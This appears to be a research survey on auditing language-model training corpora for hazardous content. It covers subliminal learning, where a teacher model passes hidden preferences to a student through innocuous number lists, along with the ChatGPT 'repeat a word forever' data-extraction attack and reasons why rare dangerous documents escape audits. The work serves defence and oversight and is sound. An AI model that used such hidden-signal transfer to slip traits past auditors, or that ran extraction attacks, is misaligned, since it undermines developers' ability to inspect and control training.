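GPT-4 did better on all four of the tasks the team tried it on.

An auditor could solve the city task with a search engine and a map. A search for "City 50337" would return all the statements about it. Each distance places the city on a circle around a known city, and three circles usually meet at a single point. This works only because every statement contains the code name. In the mixture task, the examples share no name, and in web text they may not share a format either.

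The experiments also made the task easier than real data would, because the training sets contained little except the relevant examples, while hints on the web are scattered among trillions of unrelated words. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that would matter for safety.

Later work found broader effects, though again with narrow training sets. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to answer with 19th-century bird names. The model began to behave as if it lived in that century, although a search of the training data would find only bird names.

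### Signals that nobody can read

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through text that has nothing to do with the trait. They called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely followed their design:

1. Instruct a model, the teacher, to love wolves, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
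2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about wolves.
4. Ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different ways.

Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. Afterward, the share rose to as much as 50.4% when training and test both used the model's default system prompt, which identifies it as Qwen, and to as much as 97.9% when both used one that identifies it as ChatGPT. The effect mostly disappeared when the test used a different system prompt from the one used in training, and Llama 3.1 didn't show it.

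Nief and colleagues attributed the effect to LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, adjusting the learning rate for each size of add-on. Students with the smallest add-on named the cat as their favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for students trained on all their weights. Training all the weights also transmitted the preference, but it needed far more data. Pretraining adjusts all the weights too, so the 3% is the closer comparison for a pretraining corpus, although pretraining uses far more text.

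Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student had to start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. An instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activations in a particular direction, and the student learns a similar shift from the teacher's output. How the shift affects the random numbers the teacher writes depends on the model, so a different model can't easily learn the shift from them.

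Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that the effect can occur without a shared start but is usually much weaker. They used small models and compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The last column gives the typical rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal among students that beat every control.

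| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different architecture | 14% | 2.5 |

Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers drawn with the same frequencies as the teacher's first numbers. These lists still transmitted 40 to 92% of the preference in the Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in the OLMo models. Where frequencies carry the signal, an auditor could in principle detect it by using an index to count the numbers. She would need lists from the same model without the preference for comparison, and she still could not infer from an excess of some number that the teacher liked wolves.

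Most web text carries such signals poorly, because people wrote much of it and the rest comes from many different models with different instructions. Developers also normally start pretraining from new random weights, which no earlier model shares. The concern is greater for synthetic training text, especially when a developer tunes a model on the output of another copy of the same model. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a model trained to count letters passed some of this skill to a copy of its original version through answers to ordinary instructions, rather than through numbers.

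Preferences can also pass between unrelated models through ordinary prose, but Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often spot traces of the preference in it. Such traces are closer to a paraphrase, which is readable but hard to search for. For number lists, a record of which model wrote each document is probably the most useful thing a developer can index.

### What a search can still do

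An auditor can search for each component of a conclusion and check whether anyone has already put them together. If $n_A$ documents mention one component, $n_B$ mention the other, and the corpus has $N$ documents, the number that would mention both by chance is

$$\frac{n_A\, n_B}{N}.$$

If one subject appears in 10,000 of a billion documents and another in 5,000, chance alone would put both in about 0.05 documents. If the index finds 40 documents with both, writers are connecting the two subjects, and a researcher should read those documents first. Some will be catalogs or dictionaries that mention everything, but the rest may include a review article or forum post that spells out the connection. If such a page is removed from the corpus, the model has to infer the connection, which it does less reliably.

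A count of zero proves little, since "ferry AND museum" also found nothing. She also has to know which components to combine, and she can't try every combination. From $n$ terms, she can form $\binom{n}{k}$ groups of $k$. The table uses the 6,178 terms in O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list and assumes that searches run one after another, at 20 milliseconds each.

| Terms combined | Combinations | Time to search them all |
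|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 million | 4.4 days |
| 3 | 39 billion | 25 years |
| 4 | 61 trillion | 38,000 years |

A thousand machines could search all the groups of three in about nine days. Judging what each combination implies is harder. At one minute each, the pairs alone would take one person about 160 years of full-time work. The real number of combinations is also much higher, because each term appears in many facts. For a pattern like the biased coins, where telling 70% heads from 80% takes at least 122 flips, there are far too many groups of documents to list.

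Working backward is more practical. An expert starts with a dangerous conclusion, lists the facts someone would need to reach it, and searches for those. This takes a few dozen searches instead of billions, but it covers only the conclusions the expert thought of.

### Does the missing conclusion matter?

One reply is that hazardous tasks often depend on specific details that someone had to find by experiment and write down. A model that can deduce a museum's accessibility from a timetable still can't deduce the result of an unpublished measurement. If so, filtering out the documents that contain such details, for example with a keyword list, would remove much of the danger even if the model could work out everything else.

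O'Brien and colleagues' results partly support this. Their filtered models did no better than guessing on the exam when the answer options were hidden, so they evidently hadn't reconstructed the missing knowledge from the remaining text. But the broad filter also removed many harmless documents, and presumably many hints with them. A narrower filter would leave more hints in the corpus. The models were also small, and newer models are better at connecting facts.

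A model can sometimes infer exact numbers too. GPT-3.5 learned functions such as $x + 883$ from examples of their outputs, though no document gave the constant. Likewise, a model that has read the baking times for 180 °C and 220 °C can estimate the time for 200 °C. The reply is strongest for details that don't follow from any published pattern, such as an unexpected reason why a procedure fails. Finding and removing the few documents that contain such details may be enough. The reply is weaker for quantities that vary smoothly and for the overall plan of a task, which a model may be able to assemble from textbooks that no developer would remove.

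## Finding content that nobody thought to query

An expert who works backward from dangerous conclusions covers only the ones she thought of. Every search has this limit, because an engine returns only what matches the query. A filter based on a word list has it too. C4's makers deleted every page that contained a word from their list of obscenities, but the list evidently lacked many potentially offensive words for minorities. When Elazar and colleagues checked the corpus against a different list, they found 158,000 uses of such words and only 47 uses of general offensive words.

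Other methods start from the corpus and suggest what to search for. A program counts phrases, sorts documents into groups or compares two corpora, and a person looks through the output for anything unexpected.

### Frequency tables

The simplest tables list the most common phrases, websites or document lengths in a corpus. Phrases are the hardest to count, because a large corpus has too many different ones to keep in memory. Elazar and colleagues count 10-grams approximately:

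1. Set up a large table of counters, all at zero, and an empty list of top phrases.
2. For each 10-gram in the corpus, use a hash function to pick a counter, and add one to it.
3. If the new count is high enough for the list, add the phrase and drop the one with the lowest count.

Some counts are too high because different phrases can share a counter, and others are too low because the counters have a maximum. In the published tables for mC4-en and The Stack, dozens of words and phrases have the same count of 4.29 billion, the highest number that a 32-bit counter can hold.

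Most of the most common 10-grams are runs of punctuation or website boilerplate, but a few are strange. In S2ORC, a collection of scientific papers, the most common is the letter "q" ten times in a row, which occurs 30 million times. In the captions of LAION-2B-en, "KEEP CALM AND" is one of the ten most common three-word phrases.

The website tables show that google.com supplies over 5% of the documents in mC4-en. In LAION-2B-en, the most common entry among the web addresses is the word "UNLIKELY", which occurs 33,142 times, probably because of a parsing error.

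Examining unusually common document lengths turned up phone directory pages in C4 and mathematics exercises in the Pile. It also turned up C4 pages that shuffle the same keywords to attract search engines, and roughly 90,000 RedPajama documents that seem to be user names or titles from pornographic sites.

### Maps by topic and format

*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes WebOrganizer, which gives every page one of 24 topics, such as "Health", and one of 24 formats, such as "Tutorial". The team drafted the categories from existing web directories, had a large language model apply them to sample pages, and revised the ones that caused confusion. They then trained two small classifiers to imitate the large model and ran them on 200 billion tokens of web text.

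On pages where the large model was confident, the classifiers agreed with it 93.5% of the time for topics and 91.8% for formats. The large model wasn't confident about the topic of 14% of pages or the format of 21%, so the error rate across all pages is probably higher.

The map showed how two popular quality filters change the mix of text. The table gives the share of the corpus in percent.

| Category | Before filtering | After the FineWeb-Edu filter | After the DCLM filter |
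|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |
| Politics | 7.9 | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Adult | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 9.7 | 4.9 |
| Comment sections | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Product pages | 11.5 | 4.1 | 2.8 |

Both filters raise the shares of science, tutorials and academic writing, the categories where an auditor would expect to find most technical hazards.

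*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, describes a dataset of 23.6 billion documents, each labeled in twelve categories, including a subject code similar to a library's, the type of page, and signs of faulty extraction. Users can filter by any combination of labels, with a query that takes less than 15 minutes to write. The documents fall into 14.1 million different combinations, so spending a minute on each would take one person more than a century of full-time work.

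Fixed categories, like search queries, cover only the kinds of content that somebody thought of in advance. A new kind of content ends up in the nearest existing category.

### Clusters with labels written by a model

Clustering groups documents by their text, without predefined categories. In the k-means method, a program embeds every document as a vector and picks a number of starting points among the vectors. It assigns each document to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the vectors assigned to it, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing.

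The resulting clusters have no names. A language model can label each one by comparing sample documents from inside and outside the cluster to find what sets it apart.

Wettig and colleagues also clustered their 200 billion tokens, but without having a model write labels. The clusters mostly followed topic. On a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), their agreement with the topic labels was 0.46, compared with 0.13 for the format labels. Increasing the number of clusters from 24 to 576 barely changed this. A history of gas warfare and a set of instructions for making the gas would therefore probably be in the same cluster, and an auditor would need a format classifier to separate them.

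### Comparing two corpora

An auditor who knows one corpus well can look for what is more common in another. Elazar and colleagues did this by comparing word ranks. The names of car makers such as Toyota rank around 900th in LAION-2B-en but below 6,000th in C4.

Sparse autoencoders extend the comparison from words to concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. *Position* (2025), which recommends these networks for discovering unknowns, explains that a dataset may involve many concepts, but a single sentence involves only a few. Each number, called a feature, therefore tends to stand for one recognizable concept.

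Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, compare collections of text as follows:

1. Run every document through a "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of 65,536 features become active.
2. Give each feature a label, which a language model writes after seeing ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't.
3. Calculate the share of documents with each feature in both collections, and subtract one from the other.
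4. Read the labels with the largest differences.

In tests on texts with known differences, such as movie descriptions from different genres, the top labels scored 0.75 to 0.8 on a scale where 1 means an exact match with the known difference.

The same features can reveal unexpected pairings within one corpus. If $p_i$ and $p_j$ are the shares of documents with features $i$ and $j$, and $p_{ij}$ is the share with both, the strength of the pairing is

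$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p_{ij}}{p_i\,p_j}}{\log \dfrac{1}{p_{ij}}}.$$

The score is 0 if two features are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Jiang and colleagues look for pairs with a high score whose labels have little in common, which excludes obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

To test the method, researchers mixed 990 texts from the Pile with 10 artificial ones, including Croatian text full of emojis and baseball rules in slang. The method recovered the planted pairings, such as Croatian with emojis. A language model that read the texts and listed correlations found them in only some runs, depending on the order of the texts.

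They also found a real pairing in the data used to tune Tulu 3, an open model. Math problems in a particular format went with the phrase "I hope it is correct", and the model had learned to add it when given one. An exact search could have counted the phrase immediately, but nobody had a reason to search for it.

The method has a gap that matters for audits of hazardous content. About 4,000 of the 65,536 features had no label, and Jiang and colleagues suggest this may be because Goodfire, the company that published the autoencoder, had removed many harmful features.

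The features an autoencoder learns also depend partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that some features of one autoencoder have a close counterpart in another, while others have none. An auditor who uses two autoencoders may therefore notice things they would miss with only one.

The text experiments used thousands of documents, far fewer than a pretraining corpus has. *LatentDiff* (2026) scales a related comparison to millions of images.

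### Tokens that a model barely learned

A model's vocabulary can also contain clues. Developers usually build the tokenizer from a smaller collection of text than the one they train the model on. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that when the two collections differ, some tokens may rarely or never occur in the training text. The model then learns almost nothing about these tokens and may respond erratically to prompts that contain them. The best-known example, "SolidGoldMagikarp", is a Reddit user name.

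Some tokens come from text that was common in the tokenizer's data but rare in the model's. Their vectors tend to lie apart from the rest, so a program can look for them in the model's weights without reading the corpus. An exact search can then look up the corresponding strings in the corpus. Because the text was rare in the model's data, these strings are better clues to what a developer filtered out than to what the model learned.

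*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) examines the strongest patterns in the output weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and finds groups of ethically concerning words. The paper infers that such words were overrepresented in the training text. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it with a search because the training data isn't public.

### What the methods cost

The table gives rough costs for a trillion tokens, assuming that an hour on a graphics processor (GPU) costs $2.

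| Method | Work | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Websites or document lengths | under an hour on one large machine | under $10 each |
| Most common 10-grams | 57 hours on the same machine | $540 |
| Classifier with 0.5 billion parameters | 3,750 GPU-hours | $7,500 |
| Embeddings for clustering | 3,500 GPU-hours | $7,000 |
| Sparse autoencoder with a 70-billion-parameter reader | 100,000 GPU-hours | $200,000 |
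| Barely learned tokens | no pass over the corpus | negligible |

The first two rows are scaled up from the times and prices that Elazar and colleagues report for C4. The classifier row is based on the 90,000 GPU-hours reported in *Essential-Web v1.0*, divided by its 24 trillion tokens. The embedding row is based on the speed at which Kusuma and colleagues indexed Pythia's training data. The autoencoder row is based on an assumed sustained GPU speed of 400 trillion operations a second.

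Labels for the clusters add little. If a model reads 10,000 tokens for each of 10,000 clusters, it reads 100 million tokens in total.

An auditor can also avoid most of the computation by running the autoencoder on a random sample of documents. A sample of 100,000 is plenty for features that occur in 1% of a corpus, but it will probably miss rare ones.

### Why small clusters stay hidden

All of the methods that summarize a corpus have trouble with rare content. Suppose that a corpus of a billion documents contains 200 dangerous ones on the same subject, and that a map divides the corpus into 10,000 topics with an average of 100,000 documents each. Even if all 200 are in the same topic, they make up

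$$\frac{200}{100{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

of it. If a language model reads 50 random documents to write the topic's label, the chance that none of them is dangerous is $0.998^{50}$, or about 90%. If one is, the label will still describe the other 49.

A finer map doesn't solve the problem. A map with an average of 200 documents per topic would need five million topics, and reading their labels at ten seconds each would take about seven years of full-time work.

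Classification errors make small groups even harder to see. If 6.5% of the 100,000 pages in a topic don't belong there, those 6,500 misplaced pages outnumber the dangerous ones by more than 30 to 1.

The other methods do no better. The tenth most common 10-gram in C4 occurs 748,000 times, so a phrase that occurs 200 times would not appear near the top of a table of the most common 10-grams. In the autoencoder test, the planted texts made up 1% of the collection, which is 50,000 times the share of the dangerous documents here.

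Looking at the rarest entries in a table doesn't help much either. When Elazar and colleagues sampled the rarest words in their corpora, they mostly found decorative characters and foreign words. A small sample from OpenWebText, an English corpus, contained words from 12 other languages.

Clustering only part of the corpus works better. If topic and format are independent, as they nearly are in WebOrganizer, science tutorials make up about 4.1% × 3.6%, or 0.15%, of the corpus, which is 1.5 million of the billion documents. Dividing these into 10,000 clusters gives an average of 150 documents per cluster, so the 200 dangerous ones could form a cluster of their own. But the auditor has to choose the right part of the corpus first, and she will miss any dangerous documents that the classifiers put elsewhere.

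### From a map to a search

A strange entry in a table or map is only a starting point. An auditor can follow it up in a loop:

1. Pick an entry that looks out of place, and guess what is behind it.
2. Read a few of the documents to test the guess.
3. Take a distinctive phrase from them, and use exact search to count it in the whole corpus.
4. Read a random sample of the hits, note any new names or phrases, and search for those.

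Elazar and colleagues read 100 random C4 documents that contained a run of ten question marks. In 68, the writer was being emphatic. Of the rest, 18 were unintelligible and 14 had formatting problems. The unintelligible ones might be worth another search, since wrongly decoded text can turn into question marks.

Exploration can also expose mistakes in how a corpus was built. The makers of Dolma used the tables while assembling the corpus and found a bug in their first program for removing duplicates.

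### Letting a model write the queries

A language model can suggest search terms much faster than a person, but searching with more terms doesn't necessarily find more of the relevant documents. O'Brien and colleagues used Llama to extract search terms, but tested them mostly on documents with the same vocabulary, so their results don't settle the question.

In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, language models proposed hypotheses about a collection of texts rather than search queries, so the results are only indirect evidence about querying. The models tended to suggest broad qualities such as "flawed reasoning", while the autoencoder produced more specific ones, such as asking a clarifying question. Using language models alone also cost two to eight times as much. This suggests that a model will write better queries if it starts from the unusual features of a corpus than if it only reads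 samples.

An auditor can measure the benefit directly by running her own queries and the model's separately. Suppose that hers find 60 relevant documents, the model's find 50, and 30 of these are the same. Together they find 80, a third more than she found alone. If the two sets of queries were independent, the total number of relevant documents would be about

$$\frac{60 \times 50}{30} = 100,$$

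because the model found half of her documents and so presumably found half of all of them. But a model that learned from the same textbooks as the auditor probably shares many of her blind spots. The overlap is then larger than chance would produce, and the true total is higher than 100.

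## Whether findings on open corpora carry over to closed ones

An auditor can search an open corpus as a stand-in for a model's closed one. A page in Common Crawl may well be in the closed corpus too, since many developers use that archive. A search without hits is much weaker evidence of absence, because closed corpora also contain licensed, private, scanned, user-written and machine-written text that no open corpus has.

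Suppose an auditor has 1,000 passages, half of which are in a developer's closed corpus. Suppose also that an open index contains 60% of that half and 15% of the other half, which the developer filtered out or never collected.

| | In the closed corpus | Not in the closed corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open index has the passage | 300 | 75 | 375 |
| Open index lacks it | 200 | 425 | 625 |

A hit raises the probability that a passage is in the closed corpus from 50% to 300/375, or 80%. A miss lowers it only to 200/625, or 32%. In terms of odds,

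$$\frac{P(\text{in}\mid\text{hit})}{P(\text{out}\mid\text{hit})}=\frac{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{in})}{P(\text{hit}\mid\text{out})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{in})}{P(\text{out})}=\frac{0.60}{0.15}\cdot 1=4.$$

The open index would have no hit for a passage from a scanned book that was never online, whether or not the closed corpus contains it, so a miss leaves the probability that it does at 50%.

Filtering can invalidate the inference even if both corpora come from the same crawl. If the 1,000 passages are hazardous and the developer removes 90% of such text, only 30 of the 300 shared passages remain, so a passage found in the open corpus has a 30/375, or 8%, chance of being in the closed one. Text that many sites have copied is more likely to survive, because a filter may catch it on one page and miss it on another.

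### How much the corpora overlap

Altemir Mariñas and colleagues write that Common Crawl supplied 80% of the data for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Other accounts give 60%. Both figures are based on OpenAI's paper on the model. After filtering, Common Crawl made up 410 billion of the 499 billion tokens available, or 82%, but only 60% of the text used in training, because OpenAI sampled smaller sources such as Wikipedia more heavily.

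GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, of which about 180 billion came from Common Crawl. That was 44% of the Common Crawl tokens available after filtering, so a page in the filtered collection had less than an even chance of being used in training. A page in the raw archive had a far smaller chance, because filtering had cut 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes.

An attack on ChatGPT provided more direct evidence of overlap. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word forever, it eventually began producing other text. They searched for this output in a suffix array built over nine terabytes of open corpora. For about $200 in fees, they found more than 10,000 distinct passages that matched for at least 50 tokens. An open index can therefore confirm parts of a closed corpus. But when they searched the web by hand for a sample of the output,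 they found copied passages of which the open corpora contained only about half.

For newer models, outsiders depend mostly on what developers disclose. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* calls the training-data passages in the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 model cards very brief. Cards sometimes mention filtering for hazards. In the 2025 card for its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI says it reused filters from GPT-4o, a closed model, to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Anthropic has published an experiment with a similar filter. Neither company has given outsiders a list of what its filters removed from a released model's data, so an auditor can't replace the invented 90% with a real figure.

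### The European Union's public summaries

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of their training content, although they have until August 2027 for models already on the market by then. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the summary's format.

| Kind of data | What the developer has to state |
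|---|---|
| All text | whether it is under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more |
| Public datasets | the name of each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type |
| Licensed data | whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private data | names if publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | the crawlers, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
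| User data | whether the developer used it, and from which services |
| Synthetic data | which models produced it |
| Illegal content | a general description of how the developer removed it |

The form doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and the middle size range spans a factor of 10,000, so a summary can't supply the probabilities in the example above. It also can't be relied on to show hazard filtering, because the last row covers only content that is illegal under EU law, such as child abuse images and terrorist material. Toxicology papers are legal, so a developer could remove thousands of them without mentioning it.

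OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* covers large public datasets in one sentence, which says that the data "includes text from Common Crawl". OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* has the same sentence with a different model name. Under the 3% rule, Common Crawl must make up more than 3% of the public text OpenAI used, but its share of all the text could be large or small.

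The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin has been collecting these summaries and had found 39 when enforcement began. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), most developers named common datasets such as Common Crawl without stating which version they had used, and none listed the sites they had crawled. The version matters because an auditor who knew which snapshots were used could search only those.

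A later list, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, has 80 summaries and 46 models that AIAL believes should have one but don't. It grades the summaries for transparency and usefulness, using the method in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and most Claude models got a C and a D+. Apertus got an A and an A+, but outsiders have less need for its summary because its data is open.

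Enforcement has so far concentrated on developers that have published no summary. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers on 2 August 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and reports that one set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary nor joined informal talks. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office checks only whether a developer has filled in the form properly, not whether a particular work is in the data.

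### California's law and the case for secrecy

California's AB 2013 has required a similar disclosure since January 2026. Section 3111 of the California Civil Code lists twelve items to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, and any cleaning and its purpose. Developers can give the number of data points as a general range.

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and names no dataset. It lists public data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, and puts the total at "trillions of tokens". OpenAI gives 2021 as the year it first used its datasets, although GPT-3 came out in 2020, perhaps because the law covers only systems released since 2022. In *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), the law firm Goodwin expects other developers to base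 their approach on OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures. If so, short, general answers may become the norm.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued to block the law. According to Sokhansanj, it argues that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and compels speech, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026, a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The law firm Jones Walker explains that the judge accepted that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI hadn't shown what sets its own data apart from competitors'. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* expected a ruling later in 2026.

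The trade-secret argument has some merit. Two developers can start from the same crawl and end up with models of different quality because one chose and mixed its data better, and a rival could copy those choices if they were published. The European Commission accepts this argument and designed its form to keep the details of data curation confidential. Developers also have a legal reason for secrecy that they are less likely to mention, which is that copyright holders could use a list of sources to decide whom to sue. Privacy and safety are further reasons, because a corpus can contain personal data and dangerous instructions.

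These objections to publishing a corpus apply much less to answering a single question about it, such as how often one sentence occurs, because the answer reveals almost nothing about the recipe.

### Inspection in copyright cases

Lawsuits have given a few outsiders the chance to search closed data. In 2024, a group of authors suing OpenAI agreed with the company on terms for inspecting its training data. OpenAI would provide the data at its San Francisco office, on a computer without internet access. Reviewers had to sign a confidentiality agreement and leave their phones and computers outside. They could take notes but not copy the training data into them.

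The New York Times and the Daily News searched OpenAI's data on two virtual machines that the company had set up for them. In a letter to the court in November 2024, their lawyers wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching, that OpenAI's engineers had erased the search results on one machine, and that the recovered files had lost their names and folder structure. OpenAI denied being at fault. The newspapers argued that OpenAI was better placed to search its own data. A company with an index could have done the search in far less time.

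An inspection like this can establish that a particular article is in the files. It doesn't help other auditors much, because the plaintiffs look only for their own works and the results usually stay confidential. The public mainly learns what a judge includes in a ruling. According to a 2025 ruling in a case against Anthropic, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books and bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Some of these books went into training data. Few open corpora would contain the scanned books, so searching an open corpus for a sentence from one of these books could easily find nothing even if Claude had trained on it.

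### Testing the model instead

A membership test is an attempt to infer from a model's behavior whether a text was in its training data. The simplest version is to give the model the beginning of a passage and check whether it reproduces the rest word for word. A long, unpredictable match is strong evidence that the passage was in the data, but a failure to match proves little about whether it was absent, as BLOOM's wrong ending for the *Macbeth* line showed.

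Other tests use the probabilities that a model assigns to each token. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2023, looks only at the tokens the model found least likely. If $E$ is the set containing the least likely 20% of the tokens in text $x$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}).$$

A text the model was not trained on usually contains a few words to which the model assigns low probability, and these lower the score. A text it was trained on should contain fewer such words.

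Some tests try to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers measure them by how often a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, where 50% is equivalent to guessing. Shi and colleagues reported about 72% on Wikipedia pages. But their outside texts described events from after the model's training, so the test may have detected new subjects rather than unseen pages. In 2024, Duan and colleagues tested several methods on the Pythia models, using training and outside texts from the same sources and period. Most results were below 60%.

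Suppose a test flags 10% of the texts in the training data and 5% of other texts. If a text has a 50% chance of being in the training data before the test, a flag raises that chance to 67%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 49%. Searching an open index, with the rates assumed earlier, would shift the probability more whether or not the search found the text.

Tests of whether a model was trained on particular data work better on whole collections than on single texts. Oren and colleagues (2023) relied on the fact that a benchmark's questions can usually appear in any order. If a model was not trained on the benchmark, the published order has only a 1% chance of getting a higher probability from the model than all of 99 random shuffles. The method controls false alarms well, but it can miss a benchmark that appears in the training data only once or twice, or in a different order. It also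 requires token probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

### Legal limits on open indexes

Even a public corpus can become hard to search. The Allen Institute for AI withholds its indexes of the Pile and LAION for unspecified legal reasons, and it notes that the Pile itself has been unavailable for download since October 2023 or earlier. The Pile included Books3, a large collection of pirated books that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. Searching LAION's captions could also lead users to links to illegal images.

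Infini-gram and infini-gram mini still offer searches of the Pile, so access depends partly on how much legal risk each host accepts. This access matters for research on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile. An FM-index contains the full text, so offering one for download raises the same copyright questions as offering the corpus. A service that returns only counts avoids most of these questions.

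### Searching a closed corpus without releasing it

A developer could answer questions about its corpus without releasing the text. Proposals for doing this differ in how much an outsider would have to accept without checking.

| Proposal | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer runs an index and publishes counts | nothing by itself, though a false answer could have legal consequences | whether the index is complete and the answers are true |
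| An outside auditor searches the developer's files | that a text is or isn't in those files | whether the model trained on exactly those files |
| The developer publishes a cryptographic commitment to the corpus | that a document was in the corpus on the date of the commitment | whether the model trained on that corpus |
| The developer proves the training run itself | that the stated data and code produced the model | whether the data contains dangerous text in other words |

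The EU's rules include a weak form of the first proposal. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell copyright holders who ask whether they scraped a particular website and used its content for training. The recommendation does not extend to whether a particular sentence is in the training data.

The Apertus project showed that a developer can easily afford an index. The harder problem is that a user can reconstruct the text from enough counts. A user who knows the start of a document can try every possible next word, keep the one with a nonzero count, and repeat. With 30,000 candidates at 20 milliseconds each, this takes ten minutes per word, and a program could run thousands of such searches at once. The developer could limit the number of queries or hide counts below ten, but hiding low counts would also hide the rare documents that matter most in a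 hazard audit.

An auditor with direct access could read the hits and test the index by picking random documents from the training files and checking that a search for a sentence from each one finds it. She could ask for both the raw and the filtered corpus to see what the hazard filters removed. She would also need the training logs to connect the files to the model.

A cryptographic commitment would prevent the developer from changing the corpus later. It works as follows:

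1. The developer computes a hash of every document.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains.
3. It publishes this last hash, which would change if anyone altered a single document.

To prove that a document was in the corpus, the developer supplies the neighboring hash at each level, and the auditor recomputes the path to the published hash. For three billion documents, this takes 32 hashes of 32 bytes each, or about a kilobyte. If the first list is sorted, the developer can also prove that a document is absent by showing that its hash would fall between two adjacent hashes in the list.

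But hashes match only identical documents, so this proof of absence rules out even less than an exact search that finds nothing. To prove that a phrase occurs nowhere, the developer would have to prove that it ran a search program correctly over the whole committed corpus, which takes far more computation.

None of this shows that the model learned from the committed corpus. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to check, in which the developer gives a verifier the data, the code and copies of the model saved during training. The verifier reruns parts of the training and compares each result with the next saved copy. The developer has to trust the verifier with the data.

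Zero-knowledge proofs would remove that requirement, because they let a developer prove that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs. They are still far too slow for language models. In a 2024 demonstration, each training step took about 15 minutes for a network with 10 million parameters. For now, the more realistic option is an auditor under confidentiality rules with access to the files and the training logs.
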